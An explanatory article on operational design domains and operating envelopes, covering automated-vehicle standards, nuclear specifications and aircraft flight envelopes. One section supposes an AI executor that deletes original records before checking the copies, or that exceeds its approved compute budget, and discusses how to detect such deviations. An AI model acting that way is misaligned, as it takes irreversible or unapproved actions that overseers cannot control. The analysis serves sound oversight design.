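# Operational design domains and operating envelopes: declared bounds on autonomous systems

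## What is a declared operating bound?

A declared operating bound is a limit on a system's operation, written down before the system runs so that people can check the operation against it. Engineers set such bounds for automated cars, aircraft, transistors, process plants and industrial robots. A bound may limit the weather in which a car drives, the pressure inside a reactor, or the speed of a robot arm near a worker. Together, a system's declared bounds define its operating envelope, the set of permitted combinations of values. The best-known example in automated driving is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a particular driving system is designed to operate.

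A small driverless shuttle in Eiheiji, a town in Japan's Fukui Prefecture, runs within declared bounds. In March 2023 it became the first vehicle in Japan approved at Level 4, where the system does all the driving, but only in a limited area and under set conditions. METI's *Automated Driving Vehicle Approved as Automated Operation Level 4 System* (2023), an announcement from Japan's economy ministry, lists some of those conditions. The shuttle must follow an electromagnetic guide wire, must not run in bad weather, and may go no faster than 12 km/h.

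Suppose heavy rain begins when the shuttle is halfway along its route. The motor, brakes, sensors and software all work as intended, but the rain has put the shuttle outside its bounds. MLIT, Japana's transport ministry, covers this case in its definition of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the automatic safe stop of a driverless vehicle. Under its definition, either a serious vehicle fault or an event that takes a working vehicle outside its domain can trigger the stop.

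A system can also malfunction within its bounds. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) cite robotaxis that stopped in the street and across streetcar tracks while inside their defined domain. An operator therefore needs to check separately whether a system is within its bounds and whether it is working properly.

### Bounds as tests, envelopes as sets

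A bound is a test on something measurable. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) starts with attributes such as road type, the presence of pedestrians and speed. A statement compares one attribute with a fixed value and is either true or false. A specification joins statements with "and". Shakeri's example is a vehicle that may operate on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The ODD is the set of all combinations of values that make the whole specification true.

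The same definition works for any system. Let *x* stand for the values of all the relevant variables at one moment, and let *E* be the set of values that pass every test. The state *x* is permitted if it lies in *E* and out of bounds otherwise.

An example with two variables shows what this adds to a list of limits. An imaginary shuttle travels at speed *v* in kilometres per hour, in rainfall *r* in millimetres per hour, and its bounds are *v* ≤ 40 and *r* ≤ 2. On a graph, *E* is a rectangle. A speed of 35 in rain of 1 lies inside it, and a speed of 35 in rain of 3 lies outside. But water on the road lengthens stopping distances, which Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives as one reason for having bounds. A careful designer might therefore add a third test, *v* + 10*r* ≤ 40, which cuts a sloping corner off the rectangle. A speed of 35 in rain of 1 now fails, although each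 value is within its own limit. Shakeri's simple grammar, which compares one attribute at a time with a constant, could only approximate that slope with a series of small steps.

Writing a bound as a test also exposes small ambiguities. Shakeri's vehicle is described in words as allowed to travel "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires its speed to be less than 60 km/h, so the two disagree at exactly 60 km/h. The difference is too small to cause a crash, but a monitoring program has to count 60 km/h as either within the bound or outside it.

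A larger difficulty is how to treat variables that the specification omits. Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption", under which a specification allows every value of any attribute it leaves out. The motorway example does not mention ice, so under this assumption the vehicle may drive on ice. The opposite default would forbid whatever the specification omits, which would probably make most systems unusable, since no one can list every harmless feature of a road. Hawkins warns that conditions missing from the description may also be left out of later safety work, and adds that none of the published checklists of driving conditions would claim to guarantee completeness. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) makes the more general point that these domains are meant to represent real conditions but necessarily only approximate them.

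### What a bound can limit

Some bounded variables describe conditions in the world, such as rain, daylight or the presence of pedestrians. Others describe the system's own state, such as its speed, its temperature or the pressure in its pipes. A bound can also limit the system's effects on the world, including what it moves, damages, blocks or releases. For example, the robotaxis that stopped on the streetcar tracks caused harm by disrupting other traffic. A bound can also limit resources, such as the energy, time, money or material that the system may use or hold.

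The categories are connected, and engineers often limit one variable to control another. For example, a US reactor licensing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant's specifications to limit the inventory of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems, because an accident could release too much of it beyond the site.

The system controls some of these variables but not others, and the difference matters a good deal in operation. A shuttle's controller sets the speed but cannot control the rain. Location is partly under the system's control, since a vehicle can decline to enter a street but cannot stop a road crew from changing the street it is already on. Effects depend on both the system's choices and its circumstances. For example, a vehicle chooses to stop but doesn't control whether a tram is coming. Resource use also depends on both, because the system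 decides to attempt a task and the task's difficulty helps determine how many resources the attempt uses.

A designer can hold a chosen variable inside its bound by blocking any command that would exceed it, as a speed limiter does. For a variable that the system meets but does not control, such as rain, the designer can only make the system detect a breach and respond. The system can sometimes respond by adjusting a variable it does control. In the example with the sloping corner, a shuttle doing 35 km/h in rain of 1 can return to its envelope by slowing to 30. If the rain rises to 3, the shuttle is outside its envelope at any speed.

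*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) applies this pairing to computing systems in general. It treats the domain as a set of working points, each pairing what the system delivers with the context in which it delivers it. One example is a small network of connected devices designed to support 10 packets of data per second as long as interference stays at or below -30 dB.

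### Capability, design and authorisation

People use the word "envelope" for three different sets, which causes much confusion. The capability envelope contains everything the system can physically do. The design envelope contains the conditions its makers designed and tested it for. The authorisation envelope contains what somebody with the power to decide allows it to do.

The speed a vehicle can reach may differ from the speed its maker chooses to run it at and the speed a regulator allows. Nuro, a Californian company that makes driverless delivery vehicles, is an example. In BusinessGhana's *Nuro is gearing up for a comeback*, Nuro's Dave Ferguson says its R3 model "will technically be able to" reach 45 mph (72 km/h), though the company would not necessarily run it that fast on the first day. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows that Nuro could test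 the R3 without a driver at 45 mph in four cities, while its permit for commercial deployment in two counties gave a speed of 25 to 35 mph. According to the same list, Mercedes-Benz's automated driving system could operate only in daytime and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), on freeways where a human driving the same car could legally go much faster.

Ideally, the authorised region lies inside the designed one, which lies inside what the machine can do. Official wording does not always reflect this. The department's entry for the robotaxi company Waymo lists "All rain, fog, and other conditions" and "All Speeds", although no car can drive at all speeds. When an authorisation is that broad, the practical limits come from the company's own design envelope, which outsiders cannot easily inspect. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, holds that a third party cannot determine a vehicle's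 complete ODD by testing it, so manufacturers must describe it in enough detail for regulators and road operators.

The AVSC treats the ODD as part of the product's design, to which authorities may add particular restrictions. In Japan, MLIT uses "ODD" as the English name for conditions that the ministry itself attaches to the vehicle. A statement that a vehicle "left its ODD" can therefore mean that it went outside either the limits its maker designed it for or the government's conditions of approval.

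Design and permission can differ in date as well as speed. According to METI, the authorities approved the Eiheiji shuttle as a vehicle, along with its operating conditions, on 30 March 2023, but did not permit driverless operation, which falls under a separate traffic law, until 11 May.

Leaving each envelope also means something different. Beyond the capability envelope, the machine cannot do what its controller commands, as when brakes fail to hold a car on ice. Beyond the design envelope, according to *Setting AI in context* (2022), nobody can guarantee the system's behaviour to any level of safety. The shuttle in the rainstorm may well reach the terminus without incident, but its makers have no tested grounds for expecting it to. Beyond the authorisation envelope, the operator has broken a condition of approval, which is a deviation in the plain sense of the word, even if the trip turns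 out to be safe.

### The parts of a usable bound

The Hill's *California grants first permit for commercial use of self-driving cars to Nuro* reported that the state's first deployment permit for driverless vehicles restricted them to "fair weather". The phrase roughly identifies a variable but sets no threshold. In the 2025 list, it includes wet pavement, light rain, and light to moderate fog, which most people would not call fair weather. Someone still has to decide how much rain counts as light.

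The nuclear industry sets its thresholds by a stricter method. In the US, a plant's operator must derive technical specifications from the plant's safety analysis, and once approved, these become an attachment to the operating licence. For example, training material from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains that if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 psig (about 91 bar), the specifications will limit pressure to 1325 psig. The limit can therefore be traced to an assumption in the safety analysis.

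A threshold can be applied only to an attribute that can be measured. Shakeri points out that a vehicle may lack the sensor for some attributes, such as smoke in the air, and that engineers have no settled way to measure others. For example, a pedestrian's position could be treated as a point or as a circle with some radius. The monitor, the component that compares measured values with the bounds during operation, therefore works on an estimate of *x*. If low sun dazzles a camera and the software misses a pedestrian, the monitor can classify the vehicle as inside *E* when it is outside. Shakeri also leaves open how long a test may fail before the failure counts, since a single raindrop on a sensor presumably should not stop a bus.

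An autonomous system must react before it reaches the limit at which harm begins, because measurements can be wrong and reactions take time. The distance between the limit at which it must react and the limit at which harm begins is called the margin. Suppose the shuttle's guide wire ends at a busy junction. At 12 km/h the shuttle covers about 3.3 metres in a second. If the monitor and brakes need one second to act, braking takes another 2 metres, and the position reading can be wrong by half a metre, then the reaction has to start at least 5.8 metres before the junction. With a shorter margin, the shuttle could enter the junction. With a much longer one, it would stop where it could have driven safely. The nuclear rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations have separate terms for the two limits, "safety limits" and "limiting safety system settings". The second are the settings at which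 protective equipment must act while it can still prevent the worst outcome.

The fallback is what happens after the monitor detects a crossing. For a car, it may be a handover to a human driver or a controlled stop in a stable state, which driving standards call a minimal risk condition. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes that the fallback has to cover both failed parts and working parts that have reached their limits. The fallback need not be a full stop. When an operating condition was not met at a uranium enrichment plant, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations required the operator to shut down the affected part of the process or take a remedial action that the plant's safety requirements already permitted.

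Last, a bound needs someone with the authority to change it, because a limit that the operator can relax in the middle of a difficult trip restrains very little. In California, a manufacturer may not deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads until the state's motor vehicle department approves its application, and under the rules that opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, the department may also impose limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. In Japan, the transport minister or the head of a regional transport bureau may attach conditions under a procedure set out in MLIT's *走行環境条件の付与の実施要領* (2020).

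### Bounds for an agent that carries out a plan

An AI executor is an AI agent that carries out a plan someone else has approved. The plan can be a step list, an ordered series of actions in which any other action or order counts as a deviation. For example, a manager might approve four steps for moving a firm's customer records: copy them to a new database, compare the copies with the originals, switch over, and delete the originals. The plan can instead be an effect-and-resource envelope, which limits what the executor may change and consume but lets it choose the steps. For the same task, an envelope might allow the executor to write to the new database and delete from the old one, but not to send anything outside the firm or use more than two hours of computing time.

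An executor can satisfy the step list and violate the envelope, or the reverse. One that compares each batch of records as it copies them departs from the step list but stays within the envelope. So does one that deletes the originals before comparing anything, which is far more alarming. An executor that follows all four steps in order may still violate the envelope by taking five hours. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that testers can support narrow claims about an agent within a "bounded mission envelope" better than broad claims about its behaviour. They also caution that weather, road classes and speeds are relatively easy to state in advance, whereas the space in which a military agent operates is contested and hard to describe in that way. Their list of failures that a check of the final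 answer would miss includes wrong ordering, which a step list is meant to catch, and irreversible side effects, which an envelope is meant to forbid. When an executor satisfies one description and violates the other, which should decide whether it has deviated?

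## How do driving standards define an operational design domain?

Engineers who write an operating envelope for an automated car can draw on several published standards. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, supplies the vocabulary, with definitions that laws, contracts and other standards can also use. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued J3016 in 2014 and revised it in April 2021. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. J3016 is voluntary and places no requirements on vehicles.

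J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These conditions can concern weather, geography or time of day, and can require certain traffic or road characteristics to be present or absent. For example, a driving feature designed for motorways might require lane markings and no pedestrians.

The phrase "or feature thereof" matters because one car can have several automated features, such as one for parking and one for motorways. Each feature has exactly one ODD of its own. ASAM therefore calls it incorrect to describe a motorway feature as having "multiple ODDs of day and night" rather than a single ODD that includes both.

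### How the ODD works with the levels

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to how driving is divided between the human and the system. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can operate at Level 4 on one road and Level 0 on the next.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | ODD | Who responds when the feature cannot continue |
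|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | None | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, with help on steering or speed | Limited | The driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and sets the speed while the driver watches the road | Limited | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | Limited | A user who must be ready to take over |
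| 4 | High driving automation | The system | Limited | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system | Unlimited | The system |

Suppose a motorway driving feature has an ODD that excludes heavy rain, and heavy rain begins. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat has to take over. If that person doesn't respond, the system may still reduce the risk, for instance by stopping in its lane. At Level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a person. Both cars have the same rain limit, but the Level 3 car has to leave enough time for the person to stop reading, for example, and understand the traffic.

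At Levels 1 and 2, the ODD mostly determines when a feature can be turned on. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, recommends that drivers be unable to turn on such a feature when its conditions are not met. A Level 5 system can operate everywhere, so it has no boundary to declare. The standards for writing ODDs are therefore aimed mainly at Levels 3 and 4.

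### Designed conditions and real ones

J3016 defines the ODD but provides no method for writing one. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, lists attributes and sets a format for statements about them. It also distinguishes the ODD from two concepts that people often confuse with it.

The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in the place where somebody wants to use the vehicle. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the vehicle right now. The ODD specifies a system, whereas the TOD describes a place where many different systems might have to operate. A deployment has no gaps when the ODD includes every condition in the TOD.

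Suppose a shuttle designed for dry and wet roads serves a town that has ten days of snow a year. Snow is part of the shuttle's target operational domain (TOD) but not its operational design domain (ODD), so the shuttle needs a way to handle it, such as staying in the depot when snow is forecast and stopping safely when the forecast is wrong. ISO requires risk mitigation measures whenever the TOD is larger than the ODD.

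ISO gives conflicting accounts of whether the TOD or the ODD is normally larger. According to one passage, the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, but a little later the ODD of any system operating in a TOD is generally expected to be a superset of that TOD. The passages can be reconciled if the first describes what developers usually find and the second describes what a buyer should ask for. ISO allows a buyer to write an ODD, so a city council can draft one as part of its purchasing requirements, while a manufacturer drafts one to show what its system can do. The developer should compare the ODD with the buyer's requirements before deployment.

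### The three classes of attribute

ISO sorts everything that can be part of an operational design domain (ODD) into three main categories, each with subcategories. Many of these categories and subcategories come from Khastgir's British specification, PAS 1883, which also gives numerical ranges.

Scenery elements are the things that stay in one place. They include zones, the drivable area, junctions, special structures such as bridges and tunnels, and temporary structures such as roadworks. The drivable area has six sub-branches, covering its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. A traffic light that changes colour and a bridge that opens for ships both count as scenery because neither changes its location.

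Environmental conditions cover air temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity. A vehicle that depends on a satellite signal can lose it between tall buildings, much as a camera can lose its view in fog. Khastgir classes rain as light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate from 2.5 to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux.

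Some attributes are hard to define precisely, even though they have standard units. PAS 1883 requires anyone setting a rain limit to state the time and area over which the rain is averaged. A gauge that averages over one minute and a weather radar that averages over a large square can give different readings for the same shower, and the rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than either reading. For snow, Khastgir resorts to visibility, meaning how far a person can see. He notes that because visibility is based on human sight, it applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light.

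Dynamic elements are things that move, namely other road users and the automated vehicle. Traffic can be specified by its density, volume, flow and types of road user, including cyclists, animals and ambulances. PAS 1883 also classes parked cars as dynamic elements. The automated vehicle's own speed is another ODD attribute.

### Writing the statements

The ISO 34503 format has inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements, with rules for making boundaries objective and for combining statements. An inclusion specifies permitted values, an exclusion specifies forbidden ones, and a conditional makes the permitted values of one attribute depend on another. A boundary is objective if two people with the same measurements must reach the same verdict. A state is permitted if the inclusions allow it, it satisfies every conditional, and no exclusion forbids it.

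A simple checklist lacks conditionals. Khastgir gives one ODD in two forms, a table of "yes" and "no" entries and a text built from phrases such as "we allow" and "we do not allow". Both allow motorways, but the text adds an exception for rain, which has no natural place in the table.

The same example shows that even a numerical limit can easily be wrong. One line allows curves with a "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]". Read literally, that is a radius of less than 2 millimetres, which no road has. Khastgir presumably meant a curvature below 1/500 per metre, which corresponds to a radius above 500 metres. A human reader easily corrects the mistake, but a program would place every bend outside the ODD.

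### A worked example

Here is a short ODD for an imaginary Level 4 bus, written in the same pattern.

| Statement | Attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Include | Drivable area type | Distributor roads, minor roads |
| Include | Speed of the bus | 0 to 70 km/h |
| Include | Rainfall at the bus, averaged over one minute | 0 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Include | Ambient light | More than 2,000 lux |
| Exclude | Special structures | Rail crossings |
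| Conditional | If rainfall is 2.5 mm/h or more | Speed of the bus at most 40 km/h |

The two speeds come from the draft of the standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), which gives the example of a system limited to 70 km/h when dry and 40 km/h in rain. In the next three situations, the bus is on a distributor road, away from any rail crossing.

| Situation | Speed | Rainfall | Light | Result |
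|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle at noon | 60 km/h | 1 mm/h | 20,000 lux | Inside |
| Shower at noon | 60 km/h | 4 mm/h | 8,000 lux | Outside: too fast for the rain |
| Dry road in a lit tunnel | 60 km/h | 0 mm/h | 200 lux | Outside: too dark |

In the shower only the conditional fails, so the bus can return to its ODD by slowing to 40 km/h. Changing speed doesn't help in the tunnel, because the light limit rules tunnels out. The writer may not have thought about tunnels, since the only structures explicitly excluded are rail crossings. If the route runs through a tunnel, the bus will leave its ODD on every trip. The writer could add a conditional that accepts 200 lux inside tunnels, but would then need evidence that the cameras work there.

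A wide bridge over the road could cause the same breach for half a second, and the bus should probably not stop for that. ISO's 2022 draft allows a boundary to include a time limit, with "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall" as the example. The light limit in the table would need a similar time limit.

Testers can use the finished statements to sort test scenarios by whether they fall inside, outside or at the edge of the ODD. ISO distinguishes a scenario from an ODD because a scenario also includes what other road users do. For example, a scenario might have a cyclist swerve in an ODD that allows cyclists. For the bus, testers could run two scenarios at 60 km/h, with rainfall of 2.4 and 2.6 mm/h, to see whether it slows down in the second.

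### When nobody mentioned the fog

The ODD for the bus does not mention fog. Under the permissive assumption that Shakeri describes, the bus may drive at 60 km/h through thick fog, as long as enough daylight gets through. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a restrictive definition as including only what the writer explicitly specifies. Under that definition, the bus may not drive in fog.

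The restrictive reading also forbids a lot that the writer surely meant to allow. The table doesn't mention other vehicles or junctions, so the bus may not encounter them. It also lists no permitted air temperatures, and because the air always has some temperature, no real conditions fall within the ODD. A usable restrictive ODD therefore has to be much longer than six lines.

If a writer forgets an attribute under the restrictive default, the bus won't leave the depot, and somebody notices on the first morning. Under the permissive default, the same omission lets the bus drive into fog with no alarm, and the writer may learn of the mistake only after a crash. For a hazardous system, that seems a strong reason to forbid by default and accept the extra work.

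The work is finite because the writer only has to address the attributes in the chosen tree. ASAM considers an ODD complete if it places every listed attribute inside or outside the boundary, although the list itself can never be exhaustive. Neither default covers an attribute missing from the list. PAS 1883 mentioned air temperature only in a note on further attributes that writers might consider, alongside hail, freezing rain and solar flares. ISO 34503 gives air temperature its own entry, but its weather headings still don't include hail, so a writer who works through them could overlook it.

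Under PAS 1883, an ODD that includes a general attribute also includes all of its sub-attributes, even those it doesn't mention. For example, a restrictive ODD that simply includes "rainfall" also includes cloudbursts. ISO's 2022 draft has the same rule and adds that a system able to handle only light rain needs an ODD that specifies rain at that level of detail.

Khastgir gives an example from the Capri project, which trialled automated vehicles among pedestrians in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The project's checklist rules out icy and flooded surfaces, and permits snow and standing water in "small depths only". The text version of the same ODD allows snow and standing water without mentioning depth, and omits ice and flooding. A reader who had only the text and assumed the permissive default would conclude that the vehicles could drive on ice.

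### From documents to code

Several organisations have published documents on describing ODDs, each with a different purpose. The AVSC's lexicon gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for describing an ODD to regulators and road operators. PAS 1883 contributed to ISO 34503, and BSI, the British standards body, later rewrote PAS 1883. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) presents the new version as a guide to using the ISO standard, with more on grammar and more examples. In April 2025, ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a data model and set of file formats for ODD descriptions (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or a structured text file and convert between the two. OpenODD also covers the TOD and the COD, so programs can compare all three.

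The main benefit of a machine-readable ODD is automated checking. ASAM's intended uses include checking whether an ODD contradicts itself, checking whether a recorded drive stayed inside it, and identifying which test scenarios a new version adds or removes. Identifying those scenarios by hand would be tedious and error-prone if the ODD had a few hundred attributes.

Skoglund and colleagues tried this with Pkl, Apple's configuration language. They turned the ISO 34503 tree into a template with separate modules for scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Each attribute has a type and often a permitted range. The direction of travel, for example, must be either right-hand or left-hand and has no default, so the writer has to choose. Other attributes have defaults, so the writer doesn't have to fill in the whole tree. They set a global maximum of 30 for the speed limit. When they entered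 31, Pkl did not produce the ODD and gave an error identifying the line of the template that the value violated.

This check shows that nobody can write 31 into an ODD based on that template, but it doesn't test whether a car would stay below 30. The published code also gives the speed without a unit. A program will compare 31 with 30 correctly whatever the unit, but people could misread the limit. Under the conventions in ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, a speed without a unit is in metres per second, so 30 would mean 108 km/h, while a reader used to European road signs would take it for 30 km/h.

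The template also reflects its author's assumptions. Skoglund and colleagues allow lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, with 2.7 as the default. Khastgir's example ODD requires lanes at least 3.7 metres wide, so anyone who entered that valid value would get an error. Where the template has a default, its author has chosen a value that the writer of the ODD may never see. Skoglund and colleagues describe their ODD as restrictive, but a carelessly chosen default could make it permissive for that attribute without the writer noticing.

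They judge that the approach only partly meets their criteria for readability, traceability and use in running tests. The Pkl code does not refer directly to the ISO taxonomy, so someone still has to translate carefully between the two. They leave checking an ODD while a vehicle is driving to future work.

### Combinations and frequencies

A tree handles attributes one at a time, but hazards often come from combinations. Khastgir himself warns developers about this, giving heavy rain with a strong breeze as an example. The format addresses this with conditional statements, which work for the combinations somebody has thought of. But thirty attributes form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and no one will review them all.

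The tree also doesn't show how often conditions occur. The ODD for the bus includes both drizzle at noon and a shower at noon at 40 km/h, though one may be far more common than the other. This difference matters when assessing how well the bus drives, though not when deciding only whether it may drive.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why with a program that tells dogs from cats. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the figure for a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. In general, if the classes in a domain occur with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … and the system succeeds in them at rates *a*₁, *a*₂, …, its overall success rate is *p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + …. A plain ODD helps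 define the classes but doesn't give their probabilities.

Wiesbrock proposes starting with a structured description of the domain, dividing the domain into classes of situation, and giving each class a probability. Assigning these probabilities directly would be infeasible for a large domain, because the probability of each condition can depend on many others. Instead, the modeller states how common each condition is by itself and describes the important dependencies as functions, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. Testers can then draw test cases in realistic proportions.

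Dependencies between conditions can greatly change how often they occur together. Suppose it rains heavily 2% of the time and a strong wind blows 5% of the time. If rain and wind were independent, they would occur together 0.1% of the time. If every heavy rain came with a strong wind, the figure would be 2%, or twenty times as much. A model with only the separate frequencies would be the same in both cases.

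This answers the complaint about frequencies well, but only partly answers the one about combinations. The model can be used to weigh combinations that its author never listed by hand, but only among attributes already in the tree. Wiesbrock wants modellers to keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within one class. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues, citing his own earlier experiments, that a rough model is still better than none. He applies the method to automatic train operation, where he can simplify the usual model of a driving scene because the area close to the track is easier to describe.

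Averages can also hide failures in the rare, dangerous situations that safety engineers most want to find. If one class of these situations occurs once in 10,000 trips, a representative sample of 1,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of including it. Testers can make up for this by testing the rare class more often, then correcting for its true frequency when they calculate the overall success rate. They still need to examine that class separately, because a system could fail in it every time and lower its overall success rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

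Wiesbrock calls a system's target environment its ODD, but ISO treats the two as separate and calls the target environment the TOD. The same bus, with the same ODD, would meet far more rain in Bergen than in Madrid, so the probability of rain depends on where the bus runs. It would be cleaner to attach the probabilities to the TOD and leave the ODD as a plain set of conditions. The ODD would then determine whether the bus may drive, and the probabilities would help predict how often it will have to stop and how well it will perform in between.

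### What ISO 34503 leaves open

ISO 34503 specifies how to describe the boundary of an operational design domain, but not where the boundary should be. ISO's 2022 draft leaves that choice to the manufacturer, and PAS 1883 lets writers replace its rainfall ranges with their own. Two companies that write "moderate rain" without giving figures can therefore mean different amounts of rain.

The three branches also leave out much of the vehicle's own condition, such as a worn tyre or a dirty lens, which is not scenery, weather or traffic. ISO covers these matters in an informative annex, under the separate name of operational design conditions. No branch covers the vehicle's effects on others either. The robotaxis that stopped across streetcar tracks could have been inside their ODD, because an ODD in this form limits the circumstances in which a vehicle drives, not the disruption it causes. Anyone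 who wanted to limit an autonomous system's effects, or its use of money or energy, would have to define those attributes themselves.

ISO also excludes the basic procedures for testing attributes and the requirements for monitoring them. The 2022 draft does set a general requirement that the system determine the approximate current values of its ODD attributes, compare them with the ODD, and predict an exit early enough to act. But the standard's scope excludes how accurate the sensors must be and how early the system must predict an exit. The draft scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes guidance to support monitoring but also excludes monitoring requirements.

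The rain limit for the imaginary bus is precise, at 7.6 mm/h averaged over one minute. But a bus doing 60 km/h covers a kilometre in that minute, so it could be well into a cloudburst before the average passed the limit.

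## How are the limits of aircraft and transistors drawn?

Under ISO 34503, the writer decides how much rain is too much. An aircraft designer has less choice, because below a certain speed the wing cannot hold the aircraft up, and above another the airframe may break. These speed limits, along with limits on altitude and the force of manoeuvres, make up the flight envelope. Power transistors have similar limits, which define their safe operating area and also depend on how long the device stays at a given operating point.

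### The slow edge and the fast edge

The lift from a wing is ½*ρV*²*SC*, where *ρ* is the air density, *V* is the speed, *S* is the wing area, and *C* is a number that depends mainly on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The pilot can increase *C* by raising the nose, but only up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle the airflow over the wing becomes turbulent, lift falls quickly, and the aircraft stalls. In level flight lift must equal weight, so the stall speed, *V*ₛ, is the speed at which the largest possible *C* gives just enough lift to support the aircraft.

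Turning or pulling out of a dive takes more lift. The load factor, *n*, is lift divided by weight, which pilots express in g. Because lift grows with the square of speed, *n* times the lift needs √*n* times the speed:

*V* = *V*ₛ × √*n*

An aircraft that stalls at 60 knots in straight and level flight will stall at 60 × √3.8, or about 117 knots, in a 3.8 g pull-up. A level turn at a 60-degree bank takes 2 g, which raises the stall speed to 85 knots. A pilot who tries to hold that turn at 80 knots will stall, although 80 knots is well above the stall speed in straight and level flight.

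The strength of its structure limits how fast an aircraft can fly. The forces of the air on the structure grow with the square of speed, and past some speed they can amplify an oscillation of the wing or tail, called flutter, until the part breaks. Test pilots approach this speed in small steps, and designers keep ordinary flight well below it.

A US rule for large aircraft, eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds*, gives two ways to set the margin between the design cruising speed and the higher design dive speed. The manufacturer can keep the cruising speed at or below 80% of the dive speed, so a dive speed of 400 knots would allow a cruise at 320. Or it can calculate the margin from a hypothetical upset in which a cruising aircraft drops onto a path 7.5 degrees lower and stays on it for 20 seconds before the pilot pulls up at 1.5 g. If thrust and drag stayed in balance, gravity would add about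 50 knots in those 20 seconds, though rising drag would reduce the gain. The calculated margin must also allow for gusts, instrument errors and differences between airframes.

An aircraft's low-speed and high-speed limits move closer together as it climbs. Stall depends on the pressure of the oncoming air, which is roughly what an airspeed indicator measures. The shock waves that shake an aircraft at high speed depend on its Mach number, its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) equates an Airbus A330's cruise at Mach 0.82 and 37,000 feet with an airspeed of about 270 knots. In standard air at that height, the aircraft's true speed is about 470 knots. It is therefore closer to its stall speed than its true speed suggests, and cannot go much faster without meeting the shock waves.

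For aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to find where buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, begins. The resulting envelope is defined by load factor, speed, altitude and weight. The rule also requires that probable accidental excursions beyond the envelope not be unsafe.

### The V-n diagram

Engineers plot the limits on speed and load factor in the V-n diagram, with speed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical axis. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* (2012), the aircraft must be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on and within the boundary. The test range for large aircraft typically runs from -1 g, where the load pushes the wings down, to 2.5 g.

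An imaginary light aircraft illustrates the shape of the envelope. It stalls at 60 knots and has a load limit of 3.8 g and a design dive speed of 200 knots. At speed *V*, its wing can produce at most (*V*/60)² g.

| Speed | Load factor the pilot wants | Most the wing can produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 knots | 2 g | 2.8 g | Inside |
| 100 knots | 3.5 g | 2.8 g | The wing stalls first |
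| 150 knots | 3.5 g | 6.3 g | Inside |
| 150 knots | 4.5 g | 6.3 g | Outside: above the load limit |
| 210 knots | 1 g | 12.3 g | Outside: above the dive speed |

The curved left edge is a limit of capability, since the aircraft stalls before crossing it. The flat top is a design limit, and above 117 knots the wing can produce enough lift to exceed it. A stall protects the wing at lower speeds if the pilot pulls too hard, but at higher speeds the pilot or the software has to protect it.

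The corner at 117 knots is the starting point for the design manoeuvring speed, usually written VA. The eCFR rule requires VA to be at least *V*ₛ√*n*, and eCFR's *§ 25.1507 Maneuvering speed* bars the manufacturer from giving pilots an operating figure above VA. Because *V*ₛ√*n* is only a minimum, a manufacturer could choose and publish 130 knots for the imaginary aircraft, and a pilot flying at that speed could exceed 3.8 g before the wing stalled. The stall also does not protect the tail from repeated full rudder movements, as the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 showed in 2001.

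The corner also shifts to a lower speed as the aircraft gets lighter. At 80% of its original weight, the light aircraft stalls at about 54 knots in level flight, and its corner falls to about 105 knots. A pilot who has burned off fuel therefore has to fly more slowly to keep the same protection.

### Limit load and ultimate load

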